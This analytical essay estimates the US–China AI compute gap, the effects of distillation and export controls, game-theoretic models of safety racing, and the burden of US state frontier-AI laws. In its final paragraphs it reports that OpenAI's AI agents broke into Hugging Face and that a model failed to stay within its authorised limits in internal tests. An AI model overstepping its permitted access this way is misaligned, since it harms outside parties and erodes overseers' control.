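Estimates of the compute gap between the United States and China range from about fivefold to fiftyfold, mainly because they compare different things. An October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited by the legal website Just Security, found that the United States controlled about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 percent, a ratio of just over five. According to ChinaTalk, the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The fiftyfold figure, from 80,000 Hours, compares how much AI computing power the two countries produce.

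Public reports suggest that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, according to the AI Futures Project. The group also estimates that American sanctions have made computing power about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. If both figures are right, American companies spent about four times as much that year but got roughly six times as much computing power.

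The ratio for leading developers is the most useful for comparing frontier models, because national totals include chips that belong to smaller developers or that companies use for other purposes.

### Which efficiency gains help the follower

A company with fewer chips can try to use them more efficiently. Epoch AI's test is whether a gain in efficiency helps the follower much more than the leader. If the leader has R times the follower's compute, and better methods multiply the leader's compute by a and the follower's by b, then

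gap in effective compute = R × a / b.

If DeepSeek publishes a technique that doubles everyone's efficiency, a tenfold gap between the leader and a follower stays tenfold. The follower narrows the gap only through gains the leader doesn't share.

A follower could make up for a shortage of compute by inventing better methods. Epoch AI accepts that a shortage of chips pushes followers towards risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, while leaders may prefer proven methods because a failed training run costs them more. DeepSeek, for example, invented a more efficient way for models to keep track of long texts. But companies with plenty of compute produced many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks followers are, if anything, likely to innovate more slowly than leaders.

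Distillation does better on this test because the leader gains much less from it. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* notes that companies at the frontier have no more advanced model to distil. Epoch AI concludes that followers probably cannot make up for a tenfold compute gap even by combining all these methods, though it doesn't rule this out if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

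### Turning a compute gap into months

Suppose the effective compute of both leader and follower grows by a factor of g each year. A follower with 1/R of the leader's effective compute is where the leader was t years ago, where gᵗ = R. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln R / ln g.

If the leader has 16 times as much compute as the follower and g is 5, t is 2.77/1.61, or 1.72 years (about 21 months). If g is 15, the same ratio gives a lag of only about 12 months, because the leader passed the follower's current level of compute more recently.

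| Compute ratio, R | Lag if g = 5 | Lag if g = 10 | Lag if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 16 | 21 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 50 | 29 months | 20 months | 17 months |

The lag grows slowly as the compute ratio rises. Raising the ratio from 5 to 50 makes the lag only about two and a half times as long, so a country with far fewer chips can still be less than two years behind.

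The right value of g depends on how quickly the follower learns new algorithms. Suppose developers' compute grows fivefold each year and better algorithms triple what they can do with it, so that effective compute grows fifteenfold. A follower with a sixteenth of the Americans' chips will be about 12 months behind if it knows all the latest algorithms. But if its algorithms are as old as the American model it has just matched, it will be about 21 months behind, because that is when the Americans last had as few chips as it has now. In this example, knowing the latest algorithms shortens the follower's lag by about nine months, not counting any gain from distillation.

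The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, and that both sides divide their chips similarly between research, training and customers. Small changes in its inputs also change the result a lot. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years, which implies a g between about 3 and 10. By that conversion, a sixteenfold advantage would equal a lead of 14 to 29 months.

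### The Institute for Progress estimate

The most influential estimate of how much China gains from copying comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. IFP converts the sixteenfold compute gap into a lead of about 13 months, based on the past relationship between compute and capability. It estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours both rely on these figures.

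In the formula, a lag of 13 months at a ratio of 16 corresponds to a g of about 13. According to 80,000 Hours, distillation has the same effect as giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That would cut the ratio from 16 to 4, and because 4 is the square root of 16, the lag would halve to 6.5 months. This matches the gap that 80,000 Hours says people observe between Chinese and American models.

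This agreement would be impressive if IFP had estimated the effect of distillation without using the observed gap. ChinaTalk describes something like this, saying that IFP calibrated its estimate against evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller models. But 80,000 Hours presents distillation as the reason the observed gap is smaller than the 13 months that compute implies. If IFP chose its distillation figure to account for that difference, the agreement proves nothing, and the figure would include the effects of other Chinese advantages, such as a clever technique.

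It is unclear from the published accounts which of these IFP did. Even if it used only the R1 experiments, it would have needed a lot of judgement, because Epoch AI found that distillation saved several times the early training compute on GPQA's science questions but hundreds of times or more on MATH. A researcher who wanted one figure for overall capability could reasonably choose a saving of two, four or eight times. With g at 13, these savings would equal about 3, 6.5 and 10 months.

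Unreleased models make the figures harder to reconcile. If the true gap is nine months, as ChinaTalk's author suspects, and compute alone implies a gap of 13, then copying recovers only four months overall. Distillation could still save Chinese developers 6.5 months if they lose 2.5 months through some other weakness, such as less experienced staff. ChinaTalk's author instead suspects that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from following, because followers also get cheaper training data and hear about new techniques.

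The 13-month lag also doesn't measure how far behind China would be without any American help. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, and they put smuggled chips in the second group. IFP's compute ratio already includes China's foreign chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If the leading Chinese developers lost two-thirds of their compute, the ratio would rise from 16 to 48 and the lag to about 18 months, even if they still knew all the latest algorithms.

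### Export controls and their gaps

The United States began banning exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim describes the controls as a useful policy that Washington repeatedly carried out badly. The first rules let Nvidia sell slightly modified chips, which DeepSeek used. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also made about three million pieces of silicon for Huawei, China's leading chip designer, through a proxy company. Heim estimates that this silicon gave China as much computing power as a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than smugglers had supplied.

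Heim still thought the controls had slowed China substantially. In the same article, he predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025. But by December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's index. o3 had come out in April, and American companies had released several better models since. This suggests that even Heim may have underestimated how much the chip shortage would hold back China's best models.

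American policy has also changed direction several times. In the summer of 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China again, and in January 2026 it approved sales of the more powerful H200. Beijing then told its AI companies to hold off on buying them, to protect China's own chip industry. So Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards normally used for games and design, which fall just below the limits in the export rules.

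Smuggling continues, but governments can reduce it. After the US government threatened to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits. China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 percent, according to 80,000 Hours.

Renting chips abroad has been the largest channel. American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but did not stop those companies from using the same chips in foreign data centres. ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, and most of the other rented chips are in Southeast Asia. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. The White House has accused Moonshot of training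 Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

When chips are scarce, selling or renting them to China reduces American compute as well as increasing Chinese compute. Amazon, for example, says it won't have enough computing power to meet demand in 2026 or 2027, so American customers would probably buy any chips that China couldn't. If American developers have 16 units of compute and Chinese developers have one, moving one unit from the Americans to the Chinese lowers the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 16 to 7.5. With g at 13, China's lag before distillation would fall from 13 months to about nine and a half.

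### The restrictions of November 2026

By November 2026 the United States had begun to cut off Chinese customers' access to rented computing power. After a scandal involving Nvidia and Megaspeed, a data-centre company, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals, according to Tom's Hardware. On 16 November the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, The Straits Times reported.

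Early signs suggest that the tighter rules matter. Reuters reported that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg reported that Asian data centres now had spare capacity. If losing rented chips doubled the compute ratio, China's lag would grow, according to the formula, by about three months with g at 13, or five months with g at 5. The effect would take time to appear, because Chinese companies keep the models they have already trained and may have others nearly ready.

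Tom's Hardware's forecast of up to nine months also accounts for the new American defences against distillation. If IFP is right that distillation narrows the gap by 6.5 months, ending it would widen the gap to about 13 months, so a nine-month forecast implies that a good deal of copying will continue. One reason to expect this, according to ChinaTalk, is that customers still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes even when the company hides its reasoning. Chinese developers can run that code to check that it works before they train on it.

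Anthropic's hope for an American lead of 12 to 24 months looks plausible at the lower end. The current sixteenfold compute gap would be enough for 12 months if Chinese developers could no longer distil American models. With g at 13, a 24-month lead would require about 170 times as much compute as China has. If American companies could also keep their algorithms secret for two years, and compute grew fivefold a year, 25 times as much would be enough. Secrecy might therefore matter as much as further chip controls, although algorithms are harder than chips to keep from crossing a border.

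### Chinese chipmaking

China could eventually escape the controls by making enough good chips itself, and it already designs competitive ones. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several technical measures, but they did not expect China to overtake the West soon. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips.

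Manufacturing is the harder problem for China. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China also lacks the fast memory that AI chips need, and the United States has banned companies from selling it to China since December 2024. Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026. The rest depended on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes, according to 80,000 Hours.

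Chip controls may also encourage China to build its own chip industry faster, since Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei. Beijing's request that companies hold off buying the H200 suggests that it sees some benefit in this. But Astral Codex Ten reports that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Epoch AI thinks the gap between the two countries' models is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, but is less sure about what happens after that. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening.

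## How copying changes the incentive to race

A developer that expects rivals to copy its work within months has less to gain from being first, so it may be less willing to skip safety work to win. But copying also keeps rivals close together, which can make the leader more worried about being overtaken. It can also make companies reluctant to invest at all. Researchers have studied these incentives with simple mathematical models of a race.

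### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of building a working AI and otherwise causes a disaster.

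A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level, because it makes no difference who wins if the AI causes a disaster. The cost of the cut is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

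safety level = µ / (e × n),

and teams choose full safety if the formula gives 1 or more. They therefore take more care when there are fewer of them, when they mind losing less, and when capability matters more than risk-taking.

The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
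|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When the teams know everyone's capability, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster to stay in front. With a lead of 1, it would take no risk. More teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. The winner is then likelier to be very capable, and very capable teams have little need to take risks.

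Armstrong and colleagues did not model copying, but their formula suggests that the timing of copying matters. If a follower copies during the race, the leader's lead shrinks and the leader becomes less careful. If the follower can copy the finished AI and share the rewards, losing is less bad, which lowers e and makes the leader more careful. If copying halved both the lead and e, the leader's safety level would stay the same.

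Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, writing from OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies are less likely to race to the bottom on safety if the first-mover advantage in AI is weak or absent, because speed is then worth less to them. They also thought companies would find it easier to cooperate on safety if a careful company lost little when its rivals were careless, and if the careless rivals gained little. Copying could help with both, since the careful company could catch up afterwards. But they presented their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

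### A worked example

Suppose two developers each choose to be fast or careful. If only one is fast, it comes first. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of coming first. The total prize is 100, and copying passes a share s of it to whoever comes second, so the winner earns 100(1 − s) and the other developer earns 100s. Each fast developer adds a 10 percent chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing.

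| A developer's choice | Its rival's choice | Average earnings if s = 0.1 | Average earnings if s = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Careful | 81 | 47.7 |
| Careful | Careful | 50 | 50 |
| Fast | Fast | 40 | 40 |
| Careful | Fast | 9 | 42.3 |

For example, a lone fast developer avoids an accident 90 percent of the time, so at s = 0.1 it earns 0.9 × 90 = 81 on average.

At s = 0.1, each developer earns more by being fast, whatever the rival does. Both therefore choose to be fast and earn 40 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had been careful. At s = 0.47, each earns more by being careful, whatever the rival does, so neither needs a rule or a promise from the other to choose it.

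The choice changes when s reaches 4/9, or about 44 percent. More generally, if each fast developer adds an accident probability of a, careful becomes the better choice when

s > (1 − 2a) / (2(1 − a)).

With an accident risk of only 1 percent, copying would have to pass on more than 49 percent of the prize to discourage haste, while a third would be enough with a risk of 25 percent. Copying therefore discourages haste most when developers already think haste is quite dangerous.

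Comparing the models' abilities is not a reliable way to estimate s, because a follower a few months behind may have a model nearly as good as the leader's and still earn much less from it. Open models' share of AI revenue, for instance, is far smaller than their share of the world's AI work.

The example's most important assumption is that copying does not shrink the total prize. If copying starts a price war, customers may get most of the benefit, leaving the two developers much less than 100 to share. The example also assumes that both developers know the accident risk, choose once and at the same time, and care only about their average earnings. It leaves out harm to anyone else, so even when both developers prefer to be careful, they might not be careful enough for the public.

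Copying would also do less to slow a race in which second place means defeat. If s is zero, being fast remains the better choice until each fast developer adds a 50 percent chance of an accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and assumes that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, will dominate the other side militarily and economically. A catastrophe would hurt both sides whoever caused it, so in that model the danger cancels out of each side's decision and does not slow the race.

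Companies can usually accept coming second because they can still sell something. A government may think it cannot accept second place if it expects a rival to dominate it, and a rival could in principle gain a lasting lead if AI speeds up its own development enough. Copying is therefore more likely to reduce the pressure to rush among American companies than between the United States and China.

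### When copying discourages investment

If copying shrinks the prize, developers may not become more careful. In the worked example, cutting the prize from 100 to 60 lowers every figure in the table by 40 percent, so the ranking of fast and careful development doesn't change. But if each developer had to spend 40 to take part, the same cut would move two careful developers from a profit of 10 each to a loss of 10 each, and they would rather not build the model at all.

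Copying can also make each developer wait for the other. Suppose that going first costs 40, copying afterwards costs 5, and there are no accidents. At s = 0.1, the leader makes a profit of 50 and the follower makes 5, so both want to lead. At s = 0.47, the leader makes 13 and the follower makes 42, so each would prefer the other to go first. If both keep waiting, neither earns anything. Opponents of AI regulation could fairly say that a rule that adds to the leader's costs might stop the investment here. A supporter could reply that the leader loses little from a delay when the profit from leading is so small.

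Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can cause both premature release and too little entry. In their model, two firms can each release an AI product now, or test it privately and perhaps release it later. Neither firm knows whether its product is safe. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it does harm. If only one firm releases a safe product early, it keeps more than half the market after the other firm enters.

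If private tests are reliable, the firms learn nothing extra from an early release, and their combined profits may be highest if both wait. But each may still release early to win the larger share of the market, which is more likely the larger that share is. If private tests are poor and the two products are very similar, each firm has a reason to wait and learn from the other's release whether the technology is safe. As a result, only one firm or neither may release early, even when their combined profits would be highest if both did.

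For a given first-mover advantage, the problem changes from premature release to too little entry as the products become more likely to be unsafe. When the danger is greater still, no firm releases early, which is also what the firms would choose if they acted together.

Firms in this model wait to learn about safety rather than to copy a rival. Copying could still matter, because anything that lets a late firm win back customers makes early release less attractive. However, Choi and colleagues found that premature release is more likely when two products tend to be safe or unsafe together. A model copied by distillation may inherit its teacher's flaws, so distillation could weaken one cause of premature release and strengthen another.

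### Watching rivals

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why two firms that both want to stop might keep going.

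In this model, progress raises a firm's profits but also the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm keeps developing as long as the percentage gain in its profits exceeds the percentage chance of disaster. If another month of work would add 5 percent to profits and bring a 3 percent chance of disaster, the firm continues. If copying reduced the gain to 2 percent, the firm would stop, provided its rival also stopped.

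If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the gain and the risk are equal. A firm can stop there because it knows its rival will see it stop and do the same. If firms find out very slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until there is a disaster.

This is consistent with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two results concern different information. A leader has a reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close behind, but a reason to stop if it sees that the rival has stopped. Independent inspectors could therefore help or harm, depending on what they reveal. The effect also depends on how much the firms trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh found that if each firm strongly suspects the other will never stop, both race to disaster. With a middling level of trust, faster detection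 can make things worse for a while, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. When the danger is high, only slowing down is stable, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its speed alone. When the danger is intermediate, racing and slowing down are both stable, so two firms could be racing only because each expects the other to. In that case, an agreement to slow down might hold without much enforcement.

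### When rules help

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied when safety rules improve on what developers would do anyway. In their model, a developer that ignores precautions works v times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to imitate whichever behaviour has been earning more.

In a short race, the final prize matters much more than the income along the way. Suppose a developer who ignores precautions moves v times as fast but runs a risk p. Developers as a group do better by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/v, but they drift towards unsafe behaviour if p is below 1 − 1/(3v), so rules help between these two values. If ignoring precautions makes a developer 50 percent faster, rules help when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. If it makes a developer only 10 percent faster, they help between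 about 9 and 70 percent. Below this range, rules leave developers as a group worse off, and above it developers take precautions without rules.

In a long race, income along the way matters more than the final prize, and careful developers usually do better without any rules. They can even be too careful, and when the risk is fairly low, Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking instead of compliance. But they measure welfare by the developers' average earnings. A government would also count harm to the public, and doing so could easily reverse that advice.

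Copying could make a short race behave more like a long one. In this model, a race is short when the final prize, divided by the number of steps needed to win it, is much larger than the income from each step. If followers can soon take much of the final prize, the prize per step falls relative to the income from each step, and developers have less reason to ignore precautions. The effect would be weaker if followers could also take the income from each step.

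A weaker first-mover advantage could greatly reduce firms' haste to release a product. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, models two firms that improve a product until they release it. As an illustration, suppose the product's quality approaches its maximum at a rate of 100 percent a year and the firms discount future profits by 10 percent a year. Under the paper's formula, a firm with no rival would wait until the product reached 91 percent of its maximum quality. With two firms, the first release would come at 65 percent quality if the first firm gets 55 percent of the market, and at just 8 percent quality if it gets 90 percent of the market.

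A minimum standard helps in this model, because neither firm can gain by releasing a product that fails it. A compulsory waiting period backfires, because firms that must stop improving a product during a three-month review submit it three months earlier. In the example with a 55 percent share, the product comes out on the same day as before, but at 55 percent quality instead of 65. Qi assumes that better products are always safer, which is doubtful for AI, since a more capable model can also do more damage. The result for waiting periods also depends on freezing the product, so a rule that let developers fix problems during the review might not backfire.

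Choi and colleagues favour reducing first-mover advantages where governments can, and regulating risky releases directly where they can't. They also summarise a 2024 model by Acemoglu and Lensman, in which society learns about AI's dangers over time and does best by adopting it slowly at first and faster later. The model supports limiting how widely people use AI early on, which a country could do while its developers continued their research.

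### Common rules and lone restraint

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

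Cheap replication lets more firms reach the frontier, which is a reason for caution about copying. Copying could make first place less valuable while increasing the number of firms that want it. In the model, limiting each firm's compute always slows development, but when there are few firms it can also make a catastrophe more likely, because firms with more compute would have put more into safety.

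Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to put numbers on the gain from a common rule. He models three American developers during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the accumulated risk of catastrophe by at least

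Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With three developers, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the threshold for accepting a month of delay is an 8.3 percent reduction in risk. Developers who set a common pace to maximise their joint profits would accept the same delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent, because a shared delay leaves everyone's place in the race unchanged and because together they count the whole risk, while each racing developer counts only a third of the risk it adds.

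| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| A head start matters half as much | 29 months | 49% |
| A head start doesn't affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets everyone's pace | 69 months | 6% |

The row in which a head start matters half as much is the closest to partial copying. Gan finds that if every developer published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and developers would slow to the pace set by the common rule even without that rule. He adds that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it reaches foreign rivals, which his model omits. So the result is a poor guide to whether American developers should publish everything.

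One developer achieves much less by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut the share of compute they spend on research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent. Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. In his model, the accord would not slow the race because it puts no limit on speed, though it could reduce the danger if audits led companies to do more safety work.

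These numbers are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, and chose κ so that racing developers would spend half their compute on research. The common rule is also extreme, because it leaves only 0.06 percent of compute for research. If the rule could delay the developers by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent. If the danger at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule without the one-year limit would still reduce it to about 4 percent, but rivalry for the prize would explain less of the difference.

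### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

Weakening the reward for being first reduces haste in the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Choi and colleagues, Qi, and Gan. Because these models otherwise have little in common, their agreement makes the direction of the effect fairly credible, as long as copying does not also bring rivals closer together during the race or add new ones. The finding that more competitors mean more danger is nearly as common but has exceptions. *Racing to the Precipice* contains one, and Gan found another, in which individual developers may slow down as rivals join if each new developer brings its own risk, although the total risk still rose in the cases he calculated.

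Other conclusions depend on the models' assumptions. According to UChicago News, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one company credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up after a small act of restraint, depending on the size of the winner's prize relative to what every survivor keeps. These models also don't show that regulation in general makes a race safer, because a safety standard, a waiting period and a limit on compute have different effects, and some of them can do harm.

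None of these papers shows that its model fits the behaviour of real AI companies or governments. Han and colleagues turned to theory partly because data on the AI race were hard to get, and Gan calls his calibration illustrative. Measurement matters because a small difference in the size of an effect can change the outcome. In the worked example, raising s from 0.1 to 0.4 changes neither developer's choice, but raising it further to 0.47 changes both.

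## How much regulation slows a developer

A law that stops a company from training models delays it far more than a law that makes it publish a report. The three American states with laws on frontier AI mostly require reports, and none makes a developer wait for a regulator to approve a model.

### What the laws require

California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

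SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Every three months, the developer must also send the state a summary of any risk assessments for models it uses internally. By the day it releases a new model, it must publish a report on its tests for catastrophic risks. Developers already publish a technical document called a system card with most new models, and this can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

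New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had already agreed with the legislature to clarify it, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds a requirement that a large developer register before building or operating a frontier model in the state, by filing a statement of its owners and contacts and paying its share of the regulator's costs.

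Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require independent audits of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check whether it has complied. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the company. The audits are not tied to model releases, so a release does not have to wait for one.

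| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk report on a new model | By the day of release | By the day of release | By the day of release |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

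The European Union's AI Act covers more models. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they built their models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Even these developers do not need a regulator's approval before release.

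### What compliance costs

The official cost estimate for SB 53 covers the state's spending, not the companies'. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), California's justice department expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants. New York makes developers pay for their regulator. If New York's office cost the same and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $400,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

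Developers' own compliance work will cost more than that, but they were already doing much of it. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily. The law makes their promises harder to break, because a developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million. A company that has promised to hold back a dangerous model must keep that promise or change its framework and publish its reasons within 30 days.

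The Illinois audit is more of a burden. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it "a significant new obligation". But the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which suggests that neither company expected the audit to slow its work much. Large companies sometimes support rules that smaller rivals would find harder to meet, so their support is only modest evidence that the audit would cause little delay.

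Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has tried to estimate the total cost. He put yearly spending at about $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research, another non-profit that tests AI models, and guessed that a large company would pay $25 million for similar work. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the testing would add at most a thousandth to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent. He allowed another 1 percent for future rules, such as outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. He calculated that a tenfold American advantage in compute would fall to about 9.8-fold.

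His figure for training may be much too high. In 2025 SB 53's supporters put the cost of training the most advanced models at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. One percent of $25 billion is $250 million, which would be a quarter of the cost of a $1 billion training run. But by one estimate, final training runs used only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. At that ratio, a developer with a $1 billion run would spend about $10 billion on research compute, and $250 million is 2.5 percent of that.

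The earlier formula for converting compute gaps into months can also convert these percentages into days. If a 2 percent rise in costs means the developer can afford 2 percent less compute, its lead shrinks by about three days when effective compute grows 13-fold a year, or five days when it grows fivefold. Even a 25 percent rise in costs would shorten the lead by only one to two months.

The weakest part of the estimate is the 1 percent figure, which came from informally asking a few unnamed people. They also thought delay was one of the main burdens, and delay is hard to express as a share of a training budget. A company that has to stop all its research for two weeks loses that time even if the paperwork costs little.

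Alexander concluded that the effect on the race is so small that we can't tell whether it helps or hurts America. This is plausible for rules that delay a developer by a few days, because some of them could also slow China. For example, verifying the location of chips would make smuggling easier to detect. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and a follower that stole those weights could close the whole gap at once. But the security a developer describes may be weak, so it is hard to say how many thefts the law would prevent.

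### Rules that make developers wait

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, could have caused longer delays. It would have required developers to have safety protocols before they began training and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A developer that could not reduce the risk enough might have had to delay a release indefinitely.

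Approval times depend a great deal on how well the regulator has organised the process. ERNIE Bot waited about six months for China's security assessment. But Abiri writes that 11 companies had approval by early September 2023, less than a month after China's rules for generative AI took effect, and that most leading Chinese models were later approved within weeks, once the paperwork was standard.

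Abiri also cites American drug approval. The Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after Congress let it charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency adopted fixed timetables. He is right that a better process saves a lot of time. But Sacks thinks America leads China by only six to nine months, so his fear of "an FDA for AI" is reasonable if he means a regulator that would take as long as the FDA does.

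A wait before release slows development much less than it slows sales. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's annual revenue from $10 billion to $14 billion, and a rule delays its release by three months. In the first year, the developer earns $13 billion instead of $14 billion, or about 7 percent less. If it also has to cut its compute by 7 percent, the formula gives a loss of about 10 to 17 days of capability.

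The loss would be larger if the rule also stopped the developer from using the model internally to help build the next one, but none of the three state laws does this.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are rough evidence of how much stopping training slows a developer. Axios reported in August that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause covered only training aimed at deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, but still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

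OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September. According to the Associated Press, it covered other training and testing with tools for its most capable models and had no end date, and OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. That safety problem was also a product defect, so OpenAI might have lost some of the time anyway while it fixed the model.

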